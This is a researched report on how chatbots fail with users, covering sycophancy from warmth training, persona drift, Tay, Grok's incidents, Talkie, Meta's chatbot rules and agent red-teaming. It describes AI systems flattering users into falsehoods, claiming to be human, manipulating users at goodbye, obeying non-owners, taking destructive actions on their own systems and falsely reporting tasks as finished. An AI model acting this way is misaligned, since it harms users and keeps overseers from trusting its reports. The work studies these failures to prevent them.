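Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, even when its developers want to change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models further on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm models with questions on trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

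The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised them by an average of 7.43 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. In one example, a user who feels low says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
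|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The damage probably came from the warmth of the training replies rather than from further training itself. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and, with one exception, did as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so an operator who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

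The researchers offer two possible causes. In human writing, kindness and honesty often conflict, and a model may learn that pattern. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training.

Instructing a model to be warm, as a shop might do with Mia, had smaller and less consistent effects, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs. The study compared each model with its original version. All five models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current products. The study also tested questions with clear answers, while much of what people discuss with a companion has no clear answer.

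### Drifting out of character

A persona set before launch may not last through a long thread. As a language model writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded these while three openly available models played 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and while the models answered normally. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal answers to get a direction, which they called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant.

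The researchers ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience, both of which a companion persona invites, moved the model furthest from the assistant end.

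Models that had moved away from the assistant end were also more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next message, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). In one case, a simulated user was cutting off contact with other people, and the Qwen model replied, "I will be with you forever". When the researchers replayed the same messages while keeping Qwen's activations within their normal range, the model offered comfort but pointed the user towards other people. This suggests the drift contributed to the bad reply. However, none of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and a study with human users might give different results.

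*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by asking them personal questions, such as which programming language they liked best, after a real coding session with more than 9,000 steps. A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no preferences might now answer "Python" and explain why. On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler text of equal length. The change often appeared early in the session, and one short reminder reversed it in nearly all the models tested.

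This does not necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps models in character, because Lu and colleagues tracked activations during short chats, while Ding and colleagues scored answers to personal questions after far longer sessions. A chatbot's claim to like Python is harmless in itself, but it shows that a chatbot may start to make human-like claims that its operator never asked for.

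The persona an operator gives a chatbot can also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a Llama model talking to a copy of itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises one suggested explanation, which is that the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation gets longer.

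### Messages that nobody asked for

A program can make a chatbot write first by running the model on a timer. In the projects Feng and colleagues examined, the assistants needed a practical reason to send a message, such as a reminder the user had set. Miru, the companion, could send a greeting just because there had been a long silence. People can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but ignoring a message that says "thinking of you" may feel like rebuffing someone.

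The projects also differed in how firmly they controlled these messages. Miru's code checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers one. In another companion project, dylan-heartbeat, the model must output a specific marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else to the user's phone without review. An inappropriate message may therefore reach the user even when the program is working as its developer intended.

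Chatbots also differ in how they handle a refusal. One companion waits longer before its next invitation to play a game, while Miru adds the user's response to its record of the relationship, where it may affect later messages. Neuroscience News' *AI Companion Chatbots Linked to Rising Reports of Harassment and Harm* describes over 800 reviews in which users reported that a companion chatbot harassed them, often continuing after they asked it to stop.

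Users often ignore unprompted messages. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports a study of a companion chatbot in which users answered 22.4% of these messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of the chatbot's ordinary replies. The software had already narrowed 56,289 candidate thoughts down to 441 messages.

A well-chosen message can still mean a great deal. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. One had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. When a timer later activated her companion, it looked up the school's website, and she was moved. She knew she had programmed the timer, but she regarded the search as the companion's own decision. People who credit a chatbot with a kind choice may well take an unkind message as deliberate too, though the interviews didn't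 test this.

Even without a persona, software can raise a topic the user didn't ask about. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Kalie Robins posted a video of herself singing in the car with her young daughter, and Meta's AI displayed a suggested question: "Who's the child passenger?" When she tapped it, the answer named both her daughters, apparently using relatives' old posts. A fixed "Learn more" button would not have singled out the child.

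### When the same words become a different act

Most people who saw the words "come and see me" under a search box would take them for a glitch or a scrap of some web page. The same words become an invitation when they arrive late in the evening from Mia, a companion chatbot that has a photograph, remembers the user's birthday and has said it misses them. The user might accept, ask for an address or feel hurt when no meeting follows.

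Dinan and colleagues draw on the philosophers J. L. Austin and Paul Grice for the idea that speakers create meaning together in context. Austin argued that people do things with words, such as promising, warning and inviting, and that they can use the same sentence to do different things in different circumstances. The human-like cues supply those circumstances. The name and picture give the user somebody to visit, the stored history suggests a relationship, and the message looks intended because it arrives unprompted.

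The effect can also turn a harmless remark into a snub. Dataconomy's *Emotional AI companions may cause psychological harm, study warns* (2025) describes a user who told a companion that their daughter was being bullied. The companion replied, "I just realized it's Monday. Back to work, huh?" The mention of Monday would be dull in a calendar notification, but as a friend's answer to that news it was dismissive, and the user was very frustrated. This explanation rests on an argument about how language works, since none of these studies compared reactions to identical words from a search box and a persona.

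### The case for human-like design

After talking with a chatbot, 76.2% of the participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study said they would prefer a more human-like one. The second study found no sign of the excessive trust that critics fear. In a game with real incentives, participants entrusted the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions. The conversations were brief and about harmless subjects, so the result may not apply to someone seeking medical advice or comfort in a crisis.

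The benefits also varied by country. Brazilian participants were more inclined to use the human-like chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, a version with a human name, casual tone and varied timing, but without the extra warmth, had the opposite effect. These country results come from about 100 people per version and are exploratory.

The companion builders' accounts suggest that human-like design can bring comfort, but Feng and colleagues recruited people who already had lasting relationships with their chatbots. Engagement is weaker evidence of benefit. It may mean people enjoy the conversation, but more messages also give the model more chances to send a bad reply.

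The risk differs by cue. A name, a picture and a casual tone have the least evidence against them in everyday use, apart from the sexual abuse that a female persona can attract. There is direct experimental evidence that warmth raises a chatbot's error rate, particularly when the user is sad or mistaken. A chatbot's claims to have feelings are riskier still in private threads with vulnerable users, where they can become promises that no one can keep, though this evidence comes mainly from simulated conversations. Stored guesses and unprompted messages are risky because the user may have said nothing to prompt them and often cannot see the rule behind them.

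## What goes wrong when a chatbot speaks in public or in a group?

Suppose Mia, the shop's chatbot, can join a family's group chat. The father asks about a late parcel, and Mia replies that the bicycle helmet will come on Saturday. The answer is correct and would have been helpful in a private thread, but the helmet is a birthday present, and the girl it's for can read the group chat too. Then her brother writes, "Mum says cancel it." He didn't place the order, and Mia can't verify that his mother said that.

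A shop's website requires a login, so only the account holder can see or cancel an order. In a group chat, the operator's software may give the model everyone's messages as a single text, with the sender's name before each message. A developer can add code that checks the sender's account before changing an order. Without that code, the model has to infer from the text whose instructions to follow and who should see the answer.

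### Many strangers and instant publication

On a public feed, almost anyone can write to the chatbot, and users can copy one another's attempts. In a private thread, a wording that draws a vile reply may produce only that one. If the user posts the wording on a forum and it works half the time, a thousand people who copy it will get about 500 vile replies. A failure rate measured in ordinary conversations won't predict this, because users seek out the few messages most likely to cause trouble and send them repeatedly.

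The chatbot also publishes each reply immediately, usually before anyone at the company has read it. The operator can delete the post later, but not other people's screenshots of it.

Public failures are easier to find than private ones, because a journalist can search a public feed for a chatbot's insults but can see a private thread only if the user shares it. This is partly why many of the best-known cases come from public channels, so their fame doesn't show that public chatbots fail more often per reply.

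### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot made to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter (now X) on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person.

*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes Tay, a chatbot that wrote in slang and emoji, told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on people's selfies. Users soon asked it about race and politics. Tay praised Hitler, called the Moon landings a hoax and repeated a white supremacist slogan when a user asked it to. People also got it to make remarks about Hitler by sending it pictures to comment on. Tay insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of a harassment campaign, and Quinn posted a screenshot.

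Microsoft took Tay offline after sixteen hours. The account sent more than 93,000 tweets in total. If almost all of them fell within those hours, it sent nearly 100 a minute, far too many for a small team to read before publication. About a week later, Microsoft reactivated Tay, then quickly withdrew it again.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March 2016 in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run studies with diverse groups of users and tested Tay under a variety of conditions, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for this one, and Lee took full responsibility for the oversight.

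### What remains uncertain about Tay

Nobody seriously disputes the dates, the offensive posts or the withdrawal, but the cause is less certain because Lee never named the vulnerability. The usual explanation is a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever a user dictated. Neff and Nagy cite a technology writer who found users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan sharing screenshots of how they had used it. A Microsoft spokesperson had earlier blamed users who abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. That phrase could mean the repeat function, the comments on pictures or both.

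It is also unclear how much Tay learned from Twitter users. In the popular account, they taught a blank program to be racist in a day. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. This is possible because Tay could draw on stored conversations, but new offensive posts could also have come from the text Microsoft used to train it before launch. Lee didn't specify in the statement how many posts Tay repeated on request, drew from stored conversations or composed itself.

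Neff and Nagy can't establish why Tay became antisocial, and they say that wasn't their aim. They analysed 1,000 tweets in which other people commented on Tay, and had no second chatbot for comparison. Their evidence concerns what people believed about Tay, including whom they held responsible, rather than how the program worked.

How Tay should be classified depends on whether it learned abuse from users or only repeated what they dictated. Dinan and colleagues named the instigator effect after Tay, but repeating a slogan that a user dictated is closer to the yea-sayer effect. Engineers can remove a repeat function in an afternoon, but to stop a program from learning abuse, they have to check everything it stores or end the learning.

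### XiaoIce, the better-behaved relative

Microsoft already had a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, released in China in 2014. Lee wrote that about 40 million people used it. Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users, mainly on the social platforms Weibo and WeChat, and Fortune gives 15 million on Weibo. These sources may be counting different things. People talked to XiaoIce about heartbreak and lost jobs, and some press coverage after Tay's collapse called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts.

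Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy even call it the same code, and conclude that a chatbot's behaviour depends on the people and the setting as well as the program. They point out that the Chinese networks XiaoIce ran on were less public than Twitter, which had a known culture of harassment and pranks.

The contrast between Tay and XiaoIce is evidence against the idea that the technology alone made Tay's collapse inevitable, but we can't tell from it which difference mattered. The two chatbots also differed in language, in the text they were built from and in how long their developers had spent correcting them, and Chinese platforms censor political speech. XiaoIce's good reputation is weak evidence in any case, because reporters would rarely have seen offensive replies in private threads.

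### Grok and its standing instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, launched in November 2023 and was trained partly on posts from X, according to PolitiFact. Anyone who mentions Grok's public X account in a post can get a public reply. xAI traced the worst of Grok's written posts in 2025 to its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

On 14 May 2025, users who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match or the name of HBO's streaming service got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also describes a similar case from that February, when Grok briefly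 ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change.

In May, one edit to Grok's prompts affected every thread at once, so no crowd was needed to provoke the replies. They stopped within hours, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that many of them disappeared from X. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

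Grok failed again less than two months later. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, is the company's most detailed explanation of any of these failures. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored discarded instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run, before xAI disabled the bot.

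xAI's engineers looked for the cause partly by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault goes away. They singled out three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

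In a public thread, the yea-sayer effect can lead a chatbot to agree with the whole thread rather than a single user. If the first five posts under a news story are hateful, a model told to match their tone will probably write another hateful post, which the software may then include in the input for its next reply. Musk gave a simpler explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

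Neither explanation covers everything. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another change, made on the Sunday before the posts, which instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Musk had complained that Grok's answers about political violence parroted the media. xAI blamed the later update, not this one, and outsiders can't tell from the posts alone which change had which effect.

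xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Its promises from May hadn't prevented the July failure. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers asked which checks the company had actually introduced since then. Reviewing edits to a prompt would not necessarily catch a fault elsewhere in the code that adds old instructions to it.

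### Millions of images on request

Grok's largest public failure involved images, and xAI did not attribute it to a faulty update. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the bot's account with requests to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

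The crowd's influence is well documented in this case. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher in Dublin, in which users coached one another on how to word requests. Some asked Grok to remove women's clothing in replies directly under their selfies, where the women and their followers could see the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gave other estimates. The figures differ mainly because each group counted something different.

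| Who counted | Material | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | About 65% | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | 53% | People in minimal clothing |
| Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly 75% | Requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added |

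The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated that to a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Conger and colleagues also compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual images of real people, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't equivalent, but the difference in scale is enormous. The experts they consulted considered the spread on X unique because it was so public and so large.

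X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January and announced the following week that the Grok account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikini images but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some pictures stayed available through direct links after the posts were deleted.

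MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX on 1 December 2026. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that staff warnings went unheeded.

### When the chatbot explains itself

In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and posted a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the chatbot had repeated inflammatory text from users' profiles. Grok blamed prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it and act on it as though it were a legitimate instruction. This fits the reported facts, but it is only Grok's own explanation.

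When a chatbot explains its own failure, it is generating another reply, and the model normally can't inspect the changes engineers have made to the system around it. During the May 2025 failure, CNBC journalists asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote claims of white genocide. Grok denied it, but xAI soon issued a statement describing an instruction to give a specific political response. A developer assigns the error code on a shop's tracking page to a known fault, whereas a chatbot's apology can be just as fluent when its explanation is wrong.

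### Whose instructions count in a group

Grok mostly answers one post at a time. A chatbot that belongs to a group and can send email, open files and run programs has more ways to go wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six such agents, chatbots that can carry out tasks as well as write replies. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging channels, a long-term memory and other software. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and shared one server on the chat service Discord. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 on another server.

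Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 talking to the agents and trying to break them. Most of the researchers did not own the agent they were addressing. The paper describes eleven cases of failure.

Several cases were about authority. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and one accepted someone impersonating its owner. The researchers warn that a displayed name doesn't prove authority, which was also the problem with the brother's message to Mia. In other cases, agents disclosed sensitive information, got stuck in loops that wasted computing resources, or took destructive action on the system they ran on.

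One agent agreed to keep a secret for someone other than its owner and eventually disabled its own email program to protect the secret. The owner lost access to a working tool, and the agent never properly checked that the secret was gone. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Their confident messages made this technical error harder to notice.

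Agents also passed unsafe practices to each other and, in one case, libellous claims about a person. An agent could therefore harm a group member who had never written to it, because of what another agent had told it.

Some faults occurred without an attack. One agent's owner told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, but didn't tell it when to stop, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. Shapira and colleagues compare the days they then spent rewording its instructions to debugging software, except that they were correcting English instead of code.

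The paper also describes five cases in which the agents behaved appropriately, such as refusing to help forge emails and rejecting an attempt at manipulation.

### What an exploratory study can show

Shapira and colleagues set out only to prove that failures are possible, and one documented case is enough for that. They didn't estimate failure rates. Their testers were experts looking for weaknesses, so eleven failures in two weeks is weak evidence of how often an ordinary family or office would have trouble.

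The study had no control group. The researchers didn't run the same agents in private threads with the same requests, so they couldn't tell whether the shared channel caused the failures. They also didn't compare the chatbots with human assistants who had the same access, and a new employee might also obey a confident stranger who claimed to be the boss. Nor did they test software with fixed permissions, which would block a request from the wrong account however persuasive it was. The two models worked on different servers with different people, so the results don't show which was safer.

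The set-up was also unusually permissive, because agents could run almost any command and rewrite their own instructions. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents are not meant for use by several people, and the researchers knowingly went against this guidance.

However, people do put such agents into shared channels. Shane Mac, a chief executive, had connected a bot built on Grok to his bank account, and in October 2026 it revealed his balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the leak occurred after several agents shared one cloud computer. This is a single incident, but it is the same kind of failure as the disclosures on Discord, and it happened in a working business.

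### Which of Tay's causes remain

Tay's repeat function is gone, and xAI didn't mention learning from users after release when it explained the 2025 failures. But chatbots can still fail in similar ways. In August 2026, Grok repeated text from profiles without needing a special function to do so. A model can also echo a hostile thread without learning from it.

Chatbots that learn after release have returned with the OpenClaw agents. Their models stay fixed, but the agents save notes from conversations and can edit the files that hold their own instructions. A stranger's message in one conversation can therefore change how an agent treats everyone else the next day, which is what people feared was happening with Tay.

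The public setting has changed less. Users still share tricks that work on chatbots, and chatbots still post replies before anyone checks them. X also remains a source of hostile text. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British media regulator, Ofcom, was still seriously concerned about how well X removes illegal hate and terrorist content.

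The operator's part in these failures has become easier to see. Microsoft could describe Tay's failure as an attack by outsiders. By xAI's own account, the decisive changes in May and July 2025 came from inside the company, and in January 2026 its bot did what users asked until X restricted it.

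## What goes wrong in private chats and company support threads?

When Mia gives a wrong answer in a family's group chat, a relative who knows better can object before anyone acts on it. In a private thread, only the user sees the answer, and a user who is lonely, confused or twelve years old may not notice that something is wrong.

Outsiders learn of a bad private reply only if the user complains, a parent reads the phone, a reporter investigates or the operator searches its logs. The logs are the most complete record, but they contain what people said in confidence, and somebody has to decide which chats to read. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), a British non-profit newsroom, interviewed Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife. The couple review flagged chats themselves and "have to read all kinds of crazy stuff", but they don't see harmful chats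 that nobody flags.

Private threads can also run for months, so a model has more time to give in to pressure or drift out of character. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. By then the user may have confided in the chatbot for weeks and may find its advice harder to dismiss than a stranger's.

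### Talkie and the parents who read the messages

Talkie is a companion app that the Chinese company MiniMax launched in 2023. Users talk to invented characters by text or voice, often with romantic undertones. It had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

In November 2026, the Bureau and ABC News in Australia published a joint investigation in which parents in Australia and the United States said they had found sexually inappropriate and verbally abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. The reporters also obtained company documents showing that users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content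 concerns* (2026). Earlier coverage in the Herald Sun, which the Australian Psychological Society's *APS in Herald Sun* reproduces, had described role-play involving self-harm, bullying and sexual abuse.

The reporters put their findings to Apple, which removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide and gave sexual content as the reason. Accounts of the date differ. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, cites a tracking service that recorded the app's removal between 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores that carried it. Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) gives 26 November, but Faisal had reported the removal the day before. The earlier date also fits the usual practice of asking a company for comment before publication.

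The removal stopped new downloads from Apple but did not shut Talkie down. Copies already on iPhones kept working, the website stayed open, and the app remained on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. MiniMax did not answer Caixin's questions about the removal and did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Apple had also removed Talkie in 2024. Prokerala attributes the removal to objectionable user-created material. However, Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, reported unspecified "technical reasons" for what appears to be the same event. MiniMax launched a new version in 2025.

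Talkie's age limits were weak and inconsistent. Both app stores rated it for adults, but the app itself turned away only children under 14 or 16, depending on the country, and relied on users to give their real age. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that four similar services (Chai, Chub AI, Nomi and Character.AI) had no robust age checks either. Character.AI is now bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026).

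Anyone can create a Talkie character, so an abusive message might come from the creator's description, MiniMax's model, the child's own messages or all three. eSafety notes that the app's character search has filters for adult material. These can hide a character with an explicit description, but they don't check what a character with an innocent description later writes in a chat. The published accounts establish that some children received abusive messages, but not how many did or whether Talkie was worse than its rivals.

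### Meta's written rules

Staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had approved some troubling kinds of chatbot reply in writing, whereas nobody has shown that MiniMax approved the messages the parents found. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots.

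The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversation with children, within certain limits. They also let the chatbots produce false information, including about medicine. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

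Employees had decided that messages of this kind were acceptable, although none of them wrote the individual messages. A chatbot's worst replies are therefore not always unforeseen accidents. A tester who compared these replies with the rules would have passed them, so they would not have been counted as errors.

### An invitation to New York

In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had originally developed with Kendall Jenner. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, and invited him to visit an address in New York.

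In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set out to catch a train, although his wife tried to dissuade him. He fell in the dark near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. His family gave the messages to Reuters.

Dinan and colleagues' broader definition of the impostor effect covers this case, because the user believed the chatbot was human and acted on that belief. Messenger displayed a warning that AI had generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but it was much less prominent than the chatbot's claim to be real. The warning appeared at the top of the thread, and the persona's first few messages pushed it off the screen.

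The exchange was about a thousand words long. A long relationship with a chatbot may make a private thread riskier, but a vulnerable person can be harmed without one. The chatbot also did not have to break Meta's rules, as Reuters found nothing in them that prohibited a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing a meeting.

Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why its chatbots could claim to users that they were real. It said only that Big sis Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". The fall was an accident that might have happened on any trip, but he took this one because of the invitation.

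### What researchers have counted

Researchers can rarely see private threads, so most studies of companion chatbots use what people choose to publish. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis of Replika, one of the best-known companions. It covers 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users posted in an online Replika community.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories: harassment and violence, relational transgression, misinformation, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, and violations of privacy. Harassment and violence made up about a third of what they found. Relational transgressions, which include disregard, manipulation and infidelity, made up about a quarter. The reply about Monday to a parent whose daughter was being bullied belongs to this category.

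The researchers also recorded the chatbot's role in each exchange, using categories similar to the instigator and yea-sayer effects. Both roles occurred, so an operator could not solve the problem just by stopping the chatbot from raising harmful subjects.

For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) picked out the 800 or so harassment reviews mentioned earlier from 35,105 negative reviews of Replika on Google Play and grouped them by theme. In 22% of these harassment reviews, the chatbot persistently ignored limits the user had set. In 13%, it made unwanted requests to exchange photos, and 11% of the reviewers felt it was trying to manipulate them into paying for a premium subscription.

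Some of that last group may have encountered a sales technique rather than a model failure. A flirtatious message followed by a request for payment could come from training data, the operator's instructions or ordinary code that displays an offer at a chosen moment. A user's review can't show which of these was the cause, because the user sees only the message.

Neither study compared Replika with a human partner, a plainer chatbot or a conventional app, so they show what kinds of harm users report but don't show how much of it comes from the human-like design.

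*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to play the user on six popular companion apps, rather than relying on volunteers' posts. The model chatted for a while and then said goodbye. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% drew a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, which suggests that a companion app can work without them.

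The researchers recorded every reply to their goodbyes, so they could calculate how often the replies were manipulative. That rate comes from short conversations with a simulated user, and someone who has known a companion for a year might get different replies. The researchers compared companion apps only with each other, so the results don't show whether these apps are more manipulative than, say, a subscription website that makes its "cancel" button hard to find.

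### Why complaints can't give a rate

The 800 reviews in Namvarpour and colleagues' study are 2.3% of the negative reviews they examined. This percentage can't be used as the share of users Replika harassed, because most users never write a review, the sample excludes satisfied users by design, and someone who received a hundred unwanted messages may have written only one review.

The number of complaints depends on at least three things:

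complaints = users × share harmed × share of harmed users who complain

Suppose two apps each have a million users and each receive 800 complaints. In the first, 1% of users had a harmful conversation and 8% of those users complained. In the second, 8% had a harmful conversation and 1% of those users complained. Eight times as many people had a harmful conversation on the second app, even though both apps received the same number of complaints.

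Probably only a small share of people who have a bad experience with a companion chatbot complain. A child may fear losing the phone, and an adult may be embarrassed to admit to the relationship. A user who believes the chatbot's account of events may not realise anything is wrong. Publicity can increase complaints even if the chatbot has not changed, because people who read about a scandal may recognise their own experience and come forward. The Bureau spoke to a campaigner whose organisation had heard from hundreds of people and families about harm from chatbots. Those reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how many conversations went well.

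Operators know the total number of conversations, so they can estimate rates that outsiders cannot work out from complaints. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure describes what users wrote, not how often the chatbot answered badly.

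In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its AI sent to users under 18 over 30 days. It also said it had taken further measures.

The figure of one sexual reply in 5,000 is an average over all replies, including answers to homework questions, so a few teenagers could have received many sexual replies. It also depends on how Meta decided what counted as sexual, which outsiders couldn't check.

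### The parcel firm's poem

People come to a company's support account with a specific task, and they are less likely to confide in it. They are also more likely to find out that an answer was wrong, because the parcel doesn't arrive or the refund is refused. But a support chatbot writes in the company's name, so customers have good reason to treat its answers as company policy. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger incorrect advice about a refund, and a tribunal decided the dispute.

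In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD, tried to find a missing parcel through its support chatbot. The bot couldn't help or give him a phone number to reach a person. For fun, he then asked it to tell a joke, write a poem about how useless it was, and swear. It did all three and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. His screenshots drew hundreds of thousands of views within a day, as BBC News reported in *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* (2024).

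DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It disabled the AI part immediately. The company didn't explain what the update had changed.

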